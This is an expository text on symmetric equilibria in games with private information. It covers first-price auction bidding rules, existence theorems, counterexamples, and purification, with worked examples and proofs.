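For a fixed number of players, the equation uses the expected value of v when each of the others joins with probability x, instead of v(x). The two are equal when v is a straight line.

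### The first-price auction

In a first-price auction, bidders can choose any bid in an interval, so the population state is a distribution of bids, and replacing strategies with states no longer simplifies the search. But if no bidder's rivals concentrate on a single bid, raising a bid slightly raises the chance of winning only slightly, so one can simplify the search by using calculus to find the best bid.

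Suppose n bidders draw their values independently from a distribution F on [0, 1] with a continuous, positive density f. A bidder with value v who bids b gains v − b if they win and nothing if they lose. The other bids affect this bidder only through the highest one, so let H(b) be the probability that it is less than b. As *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) shows, a best response is any rule that chooses, for each value v, a bid that maximizes (v − b)H(b). Raising the bid increases the chance of winning but reduces the gain from a win.

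For example, suppose two bidders have uniform values and one of them always bids a fraction k of their value, where k is at least 1/2. If the other's value is v, a bid of b ≤ k wins with probability b/k, so its expected payoff is b(v − b)/k. This is largest at b = v/2 for every such k. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best response to a rival who does the same, which makes it a symmetric equilibrium.

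This shortcut depends on the uniform distribution. For a general F, suppose the rivals all use the same strictly increasing, differentiable bidding rule β. It makes sense for β to be strictly increasing because if bidders with a range of values made the same bid, they would often tie, and those who stood to gain from winning could do better by bidding slightly more.

A rival bids less than b if their value is below β⁻¹(b), the value for which the rule prescribes the bid b. All n − 1 rivals do so with probability F(β⁻¹(b))ⁿ⁻¹, so the interim payoff of bidding b is

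U(b, v) = (v − b) F(β⁻¹(b))ⁿ⁻¹.

In a symmetric equilibrium, b = β(v) must be the best bid for a bidder with value v, so the derivative of U with respect to b must be zero there:

−F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1) f(v) F(v)ⁿ⁻² (v − β(v)) / β′(v) = 0.

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026) explain the two terms in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*. The first is the extra amount a bidder pays for bidding slightly higher, which is due only if they win. The second is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the gain from winning. The slope β′(v) appears in the denominator because a small increase in the bid overtakes fewer rivals if their bids rise steeply with their values.

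One must differentiate the payoff with respect to b before setting b = β(v), because β describes the rivals' behaviour, which a single bidder can't change. Setting b = β(v) first would give a payoff of (v − β(v))F(v)ⁿ⁻¹, which increases as β(v) approaches zero. Maximizing this payoff would be right for bidders who had agreed to lower their bids together, but it does not give an equilibrium.

To solve the equation, let G(v) = F(v)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all the rivals have values below v. Its derivative is G′(v) = (n − 1)f(v)F(v)ⁿ⁻², so multiplying the equation by β′(v) and rearranging gives

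β′(v)G(v) + β(v)G′(v) = vG′(v).

The left side is the derivative of β(v)G(v). Integrating both sides from 0 to v gives

β(v)G(v) = ∫₀ᵛ tG′(t) dt.

There is no constant of integration because G(0) = 0 and bids are bounded. Dividing by G(v) gives the bidding rule

β(v) = (1/G(v)) ∫₀ᵛ tG′(t) dt.

In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids what they expect the object to be worth to their strongest rival, assuming that all their rivals have values below v.

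The condition on the constant is important. With two bidders and uniform values, β(v) = v/2 + C/v satisfies the differential equation for any number C. But if C = 0.01, a bidder with value 0.1 would bid 0.15, more than the object is worth to them.

For n bidders with uniform values, G(v) = vⁿ⁻¹ and the integral equals (n − 1)vⁿ/n, so

β(v) = (n − 1)v/n.

With two bidders, each bids half their value, and with five, each bids 80 per cent of it. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) likewise concludes that bidders shade their bids less when there is more competition. The number of bidders affects the equilibrium bid only through G. If two bidders draw their values from F(v) = v², then G(v) = v², the same as for three bidders with uniform values, so the equilibrium bid is 2v/3 in both auctions.

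Brown University's *The Envelope Theorem* (2025) derives the rule in another way. Let V(v) be the equilibrium payoff of a bidder with value v. If the value rises by a small amount, the bidder gains that amount whenever they win. They might also change their bid, but a small change has a negligible effect on the payoff because the original bid was already the best one. Hence V′(v) = G(v), and since a bidder with value zero gets nothing, V(v) is the integral of G from 0 to v. But V(v) is also (v − β(v))G(v), the gain from winning multiplied by the chance of winning. Setting the two expressions equal gives

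β(v) = v − (1/G(v)) ∫₀ᵛ G(t) dt.

Integrating by parts gives the same rule as before. The last term is the amount bidders shade their bids, which is v/n when values are uniform.

### Does any other bid do better?

Both derivations assume that an equilibrium of a certain kind exists and derive the form it must have. Neither proves that the resulting rule is an equilibrium, because a derivative of zero can also occur at a minimum, or at a local maximum that is worse than some more distant bid.

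For two bidders with uniform values, Kesselheim (2020), in *Bayes-Nash Equilibria*, checks every bid by completing the square. If the rival bids half their value, a bid of b ≤ 1/2 wins with probability 2b, so its expected payoff is

2b(v − b) = v²/2 − 2(b − v/2)².

The last term is never positive and vanishes only at b = v/2, so no other bid in this range does as well. A bid above 1/2 wins for certain, but so does a bid of exactly 1/2, which costs less. For a bidder with value 0.6, the payoffs are:

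| Bid | Chance of winning | Gain from winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A similar check works for any number of bidders and any F of the kind assumed above. Since β is continuous, every bid between β(0) and β(1) is the equilibrium bid for some value z. Choosing a bid in this range is therefore equivalent to choosing a value to imitate. A bidder with value v who imitates value z wins with probability G(z) and pays β(z), so their expected payoff is

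(v − β(z))G(z) = vG(z) − ∫₀ᶻ tG′(t) dt = ∫₀ᶻ (v − t)G′(t) dt.

The first equality uses the formula for β. In the last integral, G′(t) is positive, so the integrand has the same sign as v − t. The payoff therefore rises as z increases from 0 to v and falls once z exceeds v. The bidder does best by choosing z = v, which means bidding β(v).

In the table, a bidder with value 0.6 who bids 0.4 makes the bid of a bidder with value 0.8. The extra wins come against rivals with values between 0.6 and 0.8. The integral of 0.6 − t over this range is −0.02, which equals the change in expected payoff from 0.18 to 0.16.

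No type gains by bidding outside the range of β. A bid above β(1) wins for certain, but so does β(1), which costs less. No allowed bid lies below the range, since β(0) = 0.

The derivation also assumed that β is strictly increasing. The differential equation gives β′(v) = (v − β(v))G′(v)/G(v). Since β(v) is an average of values below v, β(v) < v and the slope is positive for every v > 0. The rule is therefore a symmetric equilibrium, and Bichler and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the auction has no other equilibrium.

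## When does a symmetric equilibrium exist, if mixing is allowed?

We found symmetric equilibria in the joining game and the first-price auction by solving for them. Most games are harder to solve, so it helps to know in advance whether a symmetric equilibrium exists. Every symmetric game with finitely many players and actions has one if players can randomize. This result goes back to Nash, and *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) restates it. Infinite symmetric games need further conditions, and some have equilibria but no symmetric one.

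### One map instead of many

The usual proof that a finite game has an equilibrium shows that the players have strategies that are best responses to one another, but it doesn't show that these strategies can all be the same. To find a symmetric equilibrium, let BR(s) be the set of strategies that are best for one player when all the others use s. In a symmetric game this set is the same for every player, so s is a symmetric equilibrium exactly when s belongs to BR(s).

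A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani from 1941 guarantees that such a fixed point exists under three conditions. For finitely many types and actions, all of them are easy to check:

1. The set of strategies is compact and convex. A strategy is a finite list of probabilities. The average of two such lists is another one, and any sequence of lists has a subsequence that converges to a list in the set.
2. BR(s) is never empty and always convex. Each type has a best action because there are only finitely many to compare. A mixture of two best responses is also a best response, because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities.
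3. BR has a closed graph. If r₁, r₂, … are best responses to s₁, s₂, … and the two sequences converge to r and s, then r is a best response to s. This holds because interim payoffs vary continuously with the other players' probabilities.

In the joining game with costs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and v(x) = 1 − x, only the probability p that a player with cost 0.5 joins is in doubt. If the others use p, joining is worth (2 − p)/3 on average, which is more than 0.5 if p is below 1/2 and less if p is above it. The best response therefore switches from joining to staying out at p = 1/2. At that point every probability is a best response, including 1/2 itself, so p = 1/2 is a fixed point of the best-response map. Without mixing, p could only be 0 or 1, and the map would have no fixed point.

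Nash's theorem also covers games with less symmetry than our definition requires. *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria* (2010) states that, for any group of symmetries of a game, some equilibrium stays the same under all of them. In the example of the three factories around a lake, swapping two factories changes the game, but moving all three names one place round does not. In an equilibrium that stays the same under this move, factory 1 does what factory 2 does and factory 2 does what factory 3 does, so all three use the same strategy.

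Private types add no difficulty as long as there are finitely many. We can treat each rule that assigns an action to every type as a single action in a larger game. If players choose whether to join and each has one of ten possible costs, for example, there are 1,024 such rules. The larger game is finite and symmetric, so it has a symmetric mixed equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

### A continuum of types

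With a continuum of types, a strategy is a function instead of a finite list, and the main difficulty is compactness. Suppose costs are uniform on [0, 1]. Rule k divides this interval into 2ᵏ equal pieces, and players join if their cost lies in an odd-numbered piece. As k grows, a player with a given cost keeps switching between joining and staying out, and no subsequence of the rules converges almost everywhere. But the joint distribution of costs and actions does converge. When k is large, about half the players in any range of costs join, so in the limit every type joins with probability 1/2.

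Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber therefore worked with joint distributions in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985). A distributional strategy is a probability distribution over types and actions in which the types follow the prior. The average of two distributional strategies is also a distributional strategy, so the set of them is convex. If types and actions come from compact sets, the set of distributional strategies is also compact, in the sense that every sequence has a subsequence that converges in the way just described. Balder's *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* (1988) returned to strategies that give each type its own distribution over actions and improved the result. The choice between the two forms is a matter of convenience, since an equilibrium exists in one exactly when it exists in the other, as Carbonell-Nicolau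 and McLean note in *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Bayesian Games* (2018).

Milgrom and Weber made two assumptions:

- **Equicontinuous payoffs.** A small change in actions has only a small effect on payoffs, and one bound on that effect works for nearly all types at once.
- **Absolutely continuous information.** Compare the prior with independent draws from each player's own type distribution. Any set of type combinations that has probability zero under independent draws also has probability zero under the prior.

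The second assumption gives the prior a density f relative to independent draws, which lets us move the correlation between types into the payoffs. For the two firms that buy the same fuel, f is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 when their costs match and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 when they differ. A player's expected payoff is the average of u times f when all players draw independently from their distributional strategies. The first assumption ensures that this average varies continuously with those strategies. A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, so BR(s) is never empty, and continuity also gives BR a closed graph. Convexity again follows from linearity. The final step uses Glicksberg's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional strategy sets.

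Suppose the second assumption fails because two players observe the same cost, uniform on [0, 1], and each gets 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. If both follow rule k, they always match. In the limit both toss coins and match only half the time, so the expected payoff drops from 1 to 1/2. With independent costs, they would match half the time under every rule k and in the limit. The game with a shared cost still has symmetric equilibria, such as "always join", but the general proof doesn't cover it.

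The first assumption always holds when there are finitely many actions, even if payoffs change abruptly with the number who join. Suppose joining is worth 0.8 if at most half of the others join and 0.2 otherwise. With five players and uniform costs, the expected value of joining varies smoothly with the probability q that each of the others joins, and "join if your cost is at most q" is an equilibrium for q ≈ 0.56. In a large population, the value of joining still jumps when the share of joiners passes one half. If at most half join, 80 per cent want to, and if more than half join, only 20 per cent want to. The large-population game therefore has no equilibrium, because the share who join never equals the share who want to.

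### Applying to schools with a short list

Gimbert, Mathieu and Mauras (2021), in *Constrained school choice with incomplete information*, use the theorem to find a symmetric equilibrium in the game students play when they apply through Parcoursup, the French college admission system. More than 900,000 students sign up, and each lists at most 20 wishes. They have to balance attractive schools against safe ones without knowing who their competitors are.

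In the model, a student's type determines how much they value each school and how each school scores them. An action is an ordered list of schools, up to a maximum length. In the matching algorithm, students then propose to the schools on their lists in order, and each school provisionally keeps its best applicants so far.

Payoffs are equicontinuous because there are finitely many lists. They can jump as types vary, since a slightly higher score may win a place, but the assumption only restricts how they vary with actions. The students' types are drawn without replacement, which is the same as drawing them independently and keeping only the draws in which all types differ. Conditioning in this way can't give positive probability to an event that had probability zero, so the second assumption holds too. Milgrom and Weber's theorem then gives an equilibrium. To get a symmetric one, Gimbert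 and colleagues need only change the best-response map slightly, much as described above.

One of their examples has three students, three identical schools with one place each, and only two applications per student. Types are uniform on [0, 1], and all schools prefer higher types. In one symmetric equilibrium, everyone picks one of the six possible lists at random. A student of type t then gets no place with probability (1 − t)²/3, because both rivals must have higher types and take the two schools on the student's list. In a second symmetric equilibrium, everyone lists school 3 last as a safety choice and picks randomly between the other two for first choice, which lowers the probability to (1 − t)²/4. The existence theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the students will play.

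Distributional strategies also help compute equilibria. One can approximate a continuum of types with larger and larger finite samples, solve each finite game and take the limit. If strategies were treated as functions, the limit could be meaningless, because a function could be optimal at the sampled types and arbitrary elsewhere. A distributional strategy avoids this problem because it is a joint distribution of types and actions, which puts no weight on types outside the sample. Even so, Gimbert and colleagues need extra conditions for the limit to be an equilibrium, including that two students have zero probability of getting the same score from a school.

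### Games with only asymmetric equilibria

A symmetric game can have an equilibrium without having a symmetric one, even when mixed strategies are allowed. Fey (2012), in *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria*, gave two examples with a compact action set but discontinuous payoffs. Rachmilevitch (2023), in a paper with the same title, gave two-player examples with continuous payoffs but action sets that aren't compact.

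The following game shows how this can happen. Two players each choose "north", "south" or a whole number of any size. The table gives the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other: north | Other: south | Other: number m |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| South | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Number n | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 if n > m, 1 if n = m, 0 if n < m |

One player choosing north and the other south is an equilibrium, since each gets 2 and would get at most 1.5 by switching. But no strategy is a best response to itself. If a strategy gives some number n positive probability, then n + 1 does strictly better against that strategy than n, so n can't be a best action. A symmetric equilibrium could therefore use only north and south. It would have to give each of them probability 1/2, for an expected payoff of 1, but a player could get 1.5 by switching to any number.

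If the players could choose only numbers up to N, both would name N in a symmetric equilibrium and get 1 each. This equilibrium number grows without bound as N does, so the equilibria have no limit in the original game, whose action set isn't compact. Representing each number n as the action 1 − 1/n and adding the limit point 1 makes the set compact. But the game still has no symmetric equilibrium if action 1 always gives its user 0 and loses to every number. Payoffs are then discontinuous at 1, as in Fey's case.

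A symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a symmetric equilibrium whenever it has any equilibrium. If (s, t) is an equilibrium, then by symmetry so is (t, s). Equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so (s, s) is also an equilibrium. *Symmetric zero-sum games with only asymmetric equilibria* (Xefteris, 2015) shows that this result can fail with more than two players. One of its examples is the well-known Hotelling–Downs model of elections with three candidates.

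### Games with no measurable equilibrium

In 2003 Robert Simon constructed a three-player Bayesian game with a continuum of states and no measurable equilibrium, not even in mixed strategies. In 2012 Ziv Hellman constructed a two-player game that doesn't even have an approximate equilibrium, meaning one where no player could gain more than a small amount by deviating. Without measurability, the probability that a player joins, and hence another player's expected payoff, may not be defined.

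Hellman and Levy trace these failures to the structure of the players' information. Each type in these games considers only finitely many states possible. A state's common knowledge component consists of that state, every state that some player there considers possible, every state that some player considers possible in those, and so on. Each component is countable, and the game restricted to it has an equilibrium. But there are uncountably many components, and it may be impossible to combine their equilibria into measurable strategies.

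For example, suppose the types lie on a circle of length 1, and each type wants to do the opposite of the type a fixed irrational distance c further round. Steps of length c never return to their starting point, so a rule can alternate between joining and staying out along each chain of types. But no measurable rule does this for almost all types. Under such a rule, types 2c apart would act alike, and a measurable rule that repeats after an irrational step must prescribe the same action almost everywhere, so it can't alternate. Everyone tossing a coin would solve the problem here, but not in Simon's game.

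Hellman and Levy prove that a measurable equilibrium exists whenever the common knowledge structure is separable, which roughly means that a countable list of yes-or-no questions identifies the component. If the structure isn't separable, some game with that structure has no measurable equilibrium. Milgrom and Weber's second assumption excludes Simon's and Hellman's games, because each type's belief in those games is concentrated on a few types of the other players that independent draws from a continuum would almost never produce. Making a game symmetric doesn't guarantee a measurable equilibrium either. Simon's game would become symmetric if chance assigned the roles, but a symmetric equilibrium of the new game would contain an equilibrium of the old one.

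### When ties make payoffs jump

Auctions violate the first assumption if bidders can bid any amount. A bidder with value 2 whose rival always bids 1 wants to bid just over 1, but there is no smallest bid above 1, so no best response exists.

*Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny 2020) gives an example with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [1, 3]. Both bid 1 − 1/n if their value is at most 2 and bid 1 if it is higher, and a coin toss settles ties. Each bidder's expected payoff is 5/8 + 1/(8n). As n grows, this strategy approaches always bidding 1, which gives each bidder an expected payoff of only 1/2. The payoffs drop at the limit because high-value bidders tie with low-value bidders there, whereas they beat them for every finite n.

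An equilibrium may still exist, though it may require mixing. Suppose each of two bidders has value 0 or 1 with equal probability. If bidders with value 1 all made the same bid below 1, each would gain by bidding slightly more. In the symmetric equilibrium, bidders with value 0 bid 0, while those with value 1 randomize, bidding at most b with probability b/(1 − b) for each b from 0 to 1/2. A bidder with value 1 who makes a positive bid b up to 1/2 wins with probability 1/(2(1 − b)) and gains 1 − b after winning, so every such bid has an expected payoff of 1/2.

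If bids must be in whole cents up to some maximum, the action set is finite and Milgrom and Weber's theorem applies again. In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin used this idea for discontinuous games in general, taking limits of equilibria on finer and finer grids. Their conditions ensure that any such limit is an equilibrium of the original game. If the game is symmetric and all players use the same grid, one can choose a symmetric equilibrium on each grid, so the limit is symmetric too. But their conditions require that the sum of the players' payoffs never drop at a limit, and it does drop in Reny's auction.

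A weaker condition, which Reny introduced in 1999, covers a large class of first-price auctions. It requires that whenever a list of strategies isn't an equilibrium, some player has a deviation that beats the payoff they would get under nearby strategies, even if the others adjust slightly. In the example, a bidder who always bids 9/8 gets at least 3/4, more than the 5/8 they had before the drop, as long as the rival's strategy is close to "always bid 1".

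To find a symmetric equilibrium, one needs to check such a condition only where all players use the same strategy. Reny presents a short proof by Bich and Laraki of one such result. Suppose there were no symmetric equilibrium. Then for every strategy z, some deviation would be profitable when everyone uses z, and the same deviation would be profitable when everyone uses any one strategy close to z. Since the strategy set is compact, finitely many of these deviations cover it, and averaging them smoothly gives a single map from strategies to better replies. This map has a fixed point, which would be a strategy that is a strictly better reply to itself than itself, a contradiction. The proof uses the one-map device with better replies instead of best replies, so it works even where no best reply exists.

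In practice, one often has to show that a deviator can avoid ties. *Distributional Competition* (2026) considers a game in which each player chooses a probability distribution. If everyone uses F and a player could gain η by switching to another distribution, the proof replaces that distribution with one that has no atoms and keeps at least half the gain. The deviator's payoff then varies continuously with the others' strategy, so the deviation is still profitable if they all move slightly away from F. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), payoffs always sum to 1. By symmetry, each of n players gets 1/n whenever all use the same strategy, so ties can't make the common payoff jump. A constant sum isn't enough by itself, however, since Xefteris's games also have one but lack a symmetric equilibrium.

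These conditions are easy to get slightly wrong. *Corrigendum to On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium* (Ewerhart and Reny, 2022) corrects one of Reny's 1999 definitions. Its counterexample has two players who each choose a number in [0, 1]. A player who chooses x gets x if the other's number is below 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. The game satisfies the old definition but has no symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies, because the best response is 1 to a number below 1/2 and 0 to any other. It has one in mixed strategies, where each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and every number therefore gives an expected payoff of 1/2.

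Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean give conditions for Bayesian games that one can check directly on the payoffs. Players must be able to protect their payoffs, up to a small loss, against slight changes in the others' actions. For all types, the sum of payoffs must never drop at a limit, and the prior must satisfy Milgrom and Weber's second assumption. Common-value auctions can meet the condition on the sum, because a tie changes who wins the object but not what it is worth. The theorem guarantees only that some equilibrium exists, but in a symmetric game the same conditions imply a symmetric one. When all players use the same strategy, each gets an equal share of the sum, so that share can't drop at a limit either. Any player with a profitable deviation can then protect enough of the gain to satisfy Reny's condition.

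In *All Games Have Equilibria*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) need neither continuity nor compactness, because they allow more strategies. They require probabilities to add up over finitely many events, but not over infinitely many. A player can then choose a number "larger than any given number", so that each whole number has probability zero although some number is certain to come up. Every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in such strategies. The theorem doesn't guarantee a symmetric one, but the game with north, south and numbers gains one, which is the limit, as N grows, of the equilibria in which both players name N.

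If both players use these strategies to name a number larger than any given number, the winner can depend on whose choice one averages over first. For any fixed choice by the first player, the second player's number is almost certainly larger, and vice versa. Khan and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by concentrating on limits of equilibria in finite versions of the game.

### Without a common prior

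In *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, Kojevnikov and Song allow players' beliefs to be inconsistent. They replace Milgrom and Weber's second assumption with the condition that a single distribution with independent types gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the beliefs of any type of any player. This condition always holds when there are finitely many types.

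In one of Kojevnikov and Song's examples, each of two players believes that the other's type is normally distributed around their own. If the two players assume different variances, no common prior can generate their beliefs, but the condition still holds. Kojevnikov and Song then construct a surrogate game in which the independent distribution serves as the common prior, and the differences in beliefs become differences in payoffs. They prove that the original game has an equilibrium exactly when at least one such surrogate has one, so existence theorems for games with a common prior apply.

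Their result doesn't guarantee a symmetric equilibrium, and games without a common prior fall outside the definition of a symmetric game used here. But if all players have the same actions and payoffs and form beliefs from their types in the same way, one can choose the independent distribution so that the surrogate game is symmetric. If the surrogate's payoffs are equicontinuous, it has a symmetric equilibrium by the one-map argument. In that equilibrium, a set of types with probability zero may take suboptimal actions, but one can correct these actions in the same way for all players. Every type assigns that set probability zero, so the correction changes nobody's incentives and yields a symmetric equilibrium of the original game.

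## When can every type play a pure strategy?

Suppose every player in the joining game has a cost of exactly 1/2, and v(x) = 1 − x as before. In a symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium, either everyone joins or everyone stays out. If everyone joins, joining is worth 0 and each player loses 1/2. If everyone stays out, joining is worth 1 and each player misses a gain of 1/2. The only symmetric equilibrium is therefore mixed. Each player joins with probability 1/2, which makes joining worth 1/2 on average and leaves everyone indifferent.

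Such an equilibrium is hard to take literally. An indifferent player has no reason to join with probability 1/2 rather than 1/3. People also rarely make decisions by tossing coins. He, Sun and colleagues (2021) trace this second objection back to the 1980s in *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games*. But if players have private types, they can often play pure strategies instead of randomizing.

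### Small differences in cost

Now suppose costs are uniform on [0.49, 0.51] and players join if their cost is at most 1/2. Half of them join, so joining is worth 1/2 and the rule is an equilibrium. Only players with a cost of exactly 1/2 are indifferent. No player randomizes, but an observer who can't see the costs will predict that each player joins with probability 1/2.

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, used this idea to justify mixed strategies in general. He starts with a game that has finitely many actions and known payoffs, and adds to each player's payoffs small random amounts that only that player observes. If these amounts are independent and have continuous distributions, each player almost always has a single best action, so the new game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. As the random amounts shrink to zero, the probability of each action approaches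 its probability in the original mixed equilibrium, a result game theorists call purification.

The random amounts don't have to be symmetric around zero. Suppose costs lie in [0.45, 0.55] and have the distribution F(c) = √((c − 0.45)/0.1), so 71 per cent of players have costs below 1/2. The equation x = F(1 − x) gives x ≈ 0.52 and a cutoff of about 0.48. The cutoff 1 − x always lies within the range of costs, so as that range shrinks towards 1/2, the share who join approaches 1/2 too.

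Harsanyi's theorem requires the original equilibrium to be regular, which roughly means that a small change in the equations that define it moves the solution only slightly. Suppose instead that joining is worth 1/2 however many people join. If all costs are 1/2, every probability of joining gives a symmetric equilibrium. But once costs vary, only people with costs below 1/2 join, which is 50 per cent of them under the uniform distribution and 71 per cent under the skewed one. Neither outcome approximates the equilibrium in which everyone joins with probability 1/3.

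### Dividing up the indifferent players

Harsanyi's method adds new types to the game. Players can instead base their choices on the types they already have. Khan and Sun prove that this works in a large population if there are finitely many actions and the distribution of payoff functions is atomless, meaning that no single payoff function has positive probability. Any equilibrium distribution can then be replaced by a symmetric one with the same action shares.

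For example, suppose a large population consists of three groups. One group, with 20 per cent of the players, has costs between 0.1 and 0.3, and another, with 40 per cent, has costs between 0.7 and 0.9. Both gain 1 − x − c from joining. The remaining 40 per cent gain k(1/2 − x), where k measures how sensitive a player is to crowding and is uniform on [1, 2]. The following is an equilibrium if three quarters of the players at each level of k join:

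| Group | Share of population | Best actions at x = 1/2 | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low costs | 0.2 | Join | 0.2 | 0 |
| High costs | 0.4 | Stay out | 0 | 0.4 |
| Varying sensitivity | 0.4 | Both | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| All | 1 | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This distribution isn't symmetric in Mas-Colell's sense, because players with the same k take different actions. Khan and Sun's proof turns it into a symmetric one in four steps:

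1. Group the types by their set of best actions at the equilibrium state. Two actions give at most three groups, and m actions give at most 2ᵐ − 1.
2. Find how much of each group takes each action. Here the indifferent group divides into 0.3 who join and 0.1 who stay out.
3. Split each group of types into pieces of those sizes. In the example, types with k up to 1.75 have measure 0.3, and the rest have measure 0.1.
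4. Give each piece the corresponding action, so players with k up to 1.75 join and those with higher k stay out.

The total share taking each action hasn't changed, because each piece is as large as the share it replaces. Payoffs depend on other players' actions only through these shares, so each type's best actions haven't changed either. Every type still takes one of its best actions, and now all players of the same type take the same action.

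The split in step 3 is possible because an atomless distribution can be divided into parts of any size. As the threshold for k rises from 1 to 2, the measure of types below it rises continuously from 0 to 0.4, so it passes through 0.3. Khan and Sun use a theorem of Lyapunov to show that such a split exists for any atomless distribution. There are usually many ways to make the split. For example, players with k above 1.25 could join instead.

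If everyone in the indifferent group had k = 1, they would all have the same payoff function, so no rule based on payoff functions could distinguish between them. The earlier game with costs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 had no symmetric pure equilibrium for the same reason.

Mas-Colell had already proved that symmetric equilibria exist under these assumptions, using more advanced results about integrating sets of choices. Khan and Sun's construction gives a simpler proof because it can rearrange any equilibrium distribution into a symmetric one.

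### What types reveal when there are few players

Radner and Rosenthal (1982), in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, prove a similar result for games with finitely many players and actions. A pure equilibrium exists if each player's private information has an atomless distribution and is independent of the other players' information and payoffs.

This follows from the splitting argument, which also yields a symmetric equilibrium if the game is symmetric. Start with a symmetric mixed equilibrium, and group types by the actions they use with positive probability. Then split each group and assign one of the group's actions to each part, so that the overall probability of every action stays the same. When types are independent and values are private, other players' strategies affect a player's expected payoff only through these probabilities. So if everyone adopts the new pure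 strategy, interim payoffs don't change, and each type still takes a best action.

Suppose that five players all have a cost of 1/2 in the joining game and wake up at independent random times drawn from the same continuous distribution. Joining if and only if you woke up before the median of that distribution is a symmetric pure equilibrium. Waking time serves the same purpose as boat colour in the fishing example. But every player is indifferent between joining and not joining, so they have no more reason to follow this rule than to follow a coin toss. In Harsanyi's version, almost every player strictly prefers their equilibrium action.

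Atomless types are not enough to let every type play a pure strategy if the types are correlated. Suppose two players with costs of 1/2 play the joining game, so each wants to do the opposite of the other. Each also sees a private number that doesn't affect payoffs. The two numbers are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. If they were independent, "join if your number is negative" would be an equilibrium. But with this correlation, players who followed the rule would make the same choice with probability 2/3, and each would often do better to switch.

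No other pure rule works for both players. In a symmetric equilibrium, whatever number a player sees, they must expect to make the same choice as the other player with probability at most 1/2. Each number can be written as the sum of a shared part and an independent private part. Given the shared part, each player joins with some probability p, so they make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is at least 1/2, with equality only when p = 1/2. No pure rule can make p equal 1/2 for every value of the shared part, because averaging the rule over normal noise smooths its variation but never removes it entirely. The players therefore make the same choice more than half the time on average, which violates the equilibrium condition. Any symmetric equilibrium must be mixed, such as both players tossing a coin.

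A symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies can exist even when types are correlated. Suppose the weather is wet or dry with equal probability, and neither player knows which. Given the weather, types in [0, 1] are independent, with density 2t in wet weather and 2 − 2t in dry weather. If both players follow the rule "join if your type is between 1/4 and 3/4", each joins with probability 1/2 in either weather, so the rule is a symmetric equilibrium of the two-player game above.

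In this example, a rule has to meet only two conditions, one for each kind of weather, and with a continuum of types there are many ways to meet both. In the normal example, it would have to meet a separate condition for every value of the shared part. Milgrom and Weber's theorem on pure equilibria also allows types to depend on a common factor, as long as that factor has finitely many values.

*Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* uses a different condition, called coarser inter-player information. Roughly, within any group of types, players must know something that has no bearing on the others' payoffs or on how likely the others' types are. They can then base their choices on it without revealing anything. If the two players with correlated normal numbers also woke up at independent random times, they could use those times and ignore the numbers. The condition always holds for independent,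 atomless types with private values.

### A continuum of actions

Splitting can fail when there is a continuum of actions. Rath, Sun and Yamashige (1995) showed in *The nonexistence of symmetric equilibria in anonymous games with compact action spaces* that a large game may then have no symmetric equilibrium distribution, even though some equilibrium distribution exists. Their example is fairly complicated, but the following two-player game has the same problem.

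Two fishing crews each choose a position between −1 and 1 along a coast, where negative numbers are west of the harbour and positive numbers are east of it. Each crew's boat works best at a distance t from the harbour. This distance is the crew's type, and the two types are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. A crew at position a whose rival is at position b gets

−| |a| − t | − (1/4) a b min(|a|, |b|).

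The first term is the loss from fishing at the wrong distance. The second term is negative if both crews are on the same side of the harbour and positive if they are on opposite sides. The second term changes with a at most half as fast as the first, so a crew of type t always chooses either t or −t.

Suppose both crews follow the same pure rule f, with f(t) equal to t or −t. Define

S(r) = ∫ᵣ¹ f(t) dt and M(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(r) dr.

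The expected value of the second term for a crew at distance t is −(1/4)aM(t). The crew therefore goes west if M(t) is positive and east if it is negative, so f(t)M(t) is never positive in equilibrium. But changing the order of integration gives

∫₀¹ f(t)M(t) dt = ∫₀¹ S(r)² dr,

which is never negative. Both can be true only if S(r) = 0 for every r. The positions would then have to cancel out over every range of types, which is impossible because each type chooses only one side. No symmetric pure equilibrium exists.

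In a mixed equilibrium, by contrast, every type can toss a coin to choose a side. The positions then cancel exactly, so both sides are equally good. The same calculation applies to a large population in which each crew faces the average of the second term over all the other crews. That population has an equilibrium distribution with half of each type on each side, but it isn't symmetric.

Khan and Sun's proof fails at the step that splits the groups. The best positions for type t are t and −t, and no other type has the same pair, so each group contains a single type and can't be split.

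If crews had to choose positions in whole tenths, all types between 0.25 and 0.35 would choose between 0.3 and −0.3. Types below 0.3 could go east and the others west, and the other groups could split the same way. With a finer grid, the rule has to alternate more often between east and west, and in the limit no pure rule exists.

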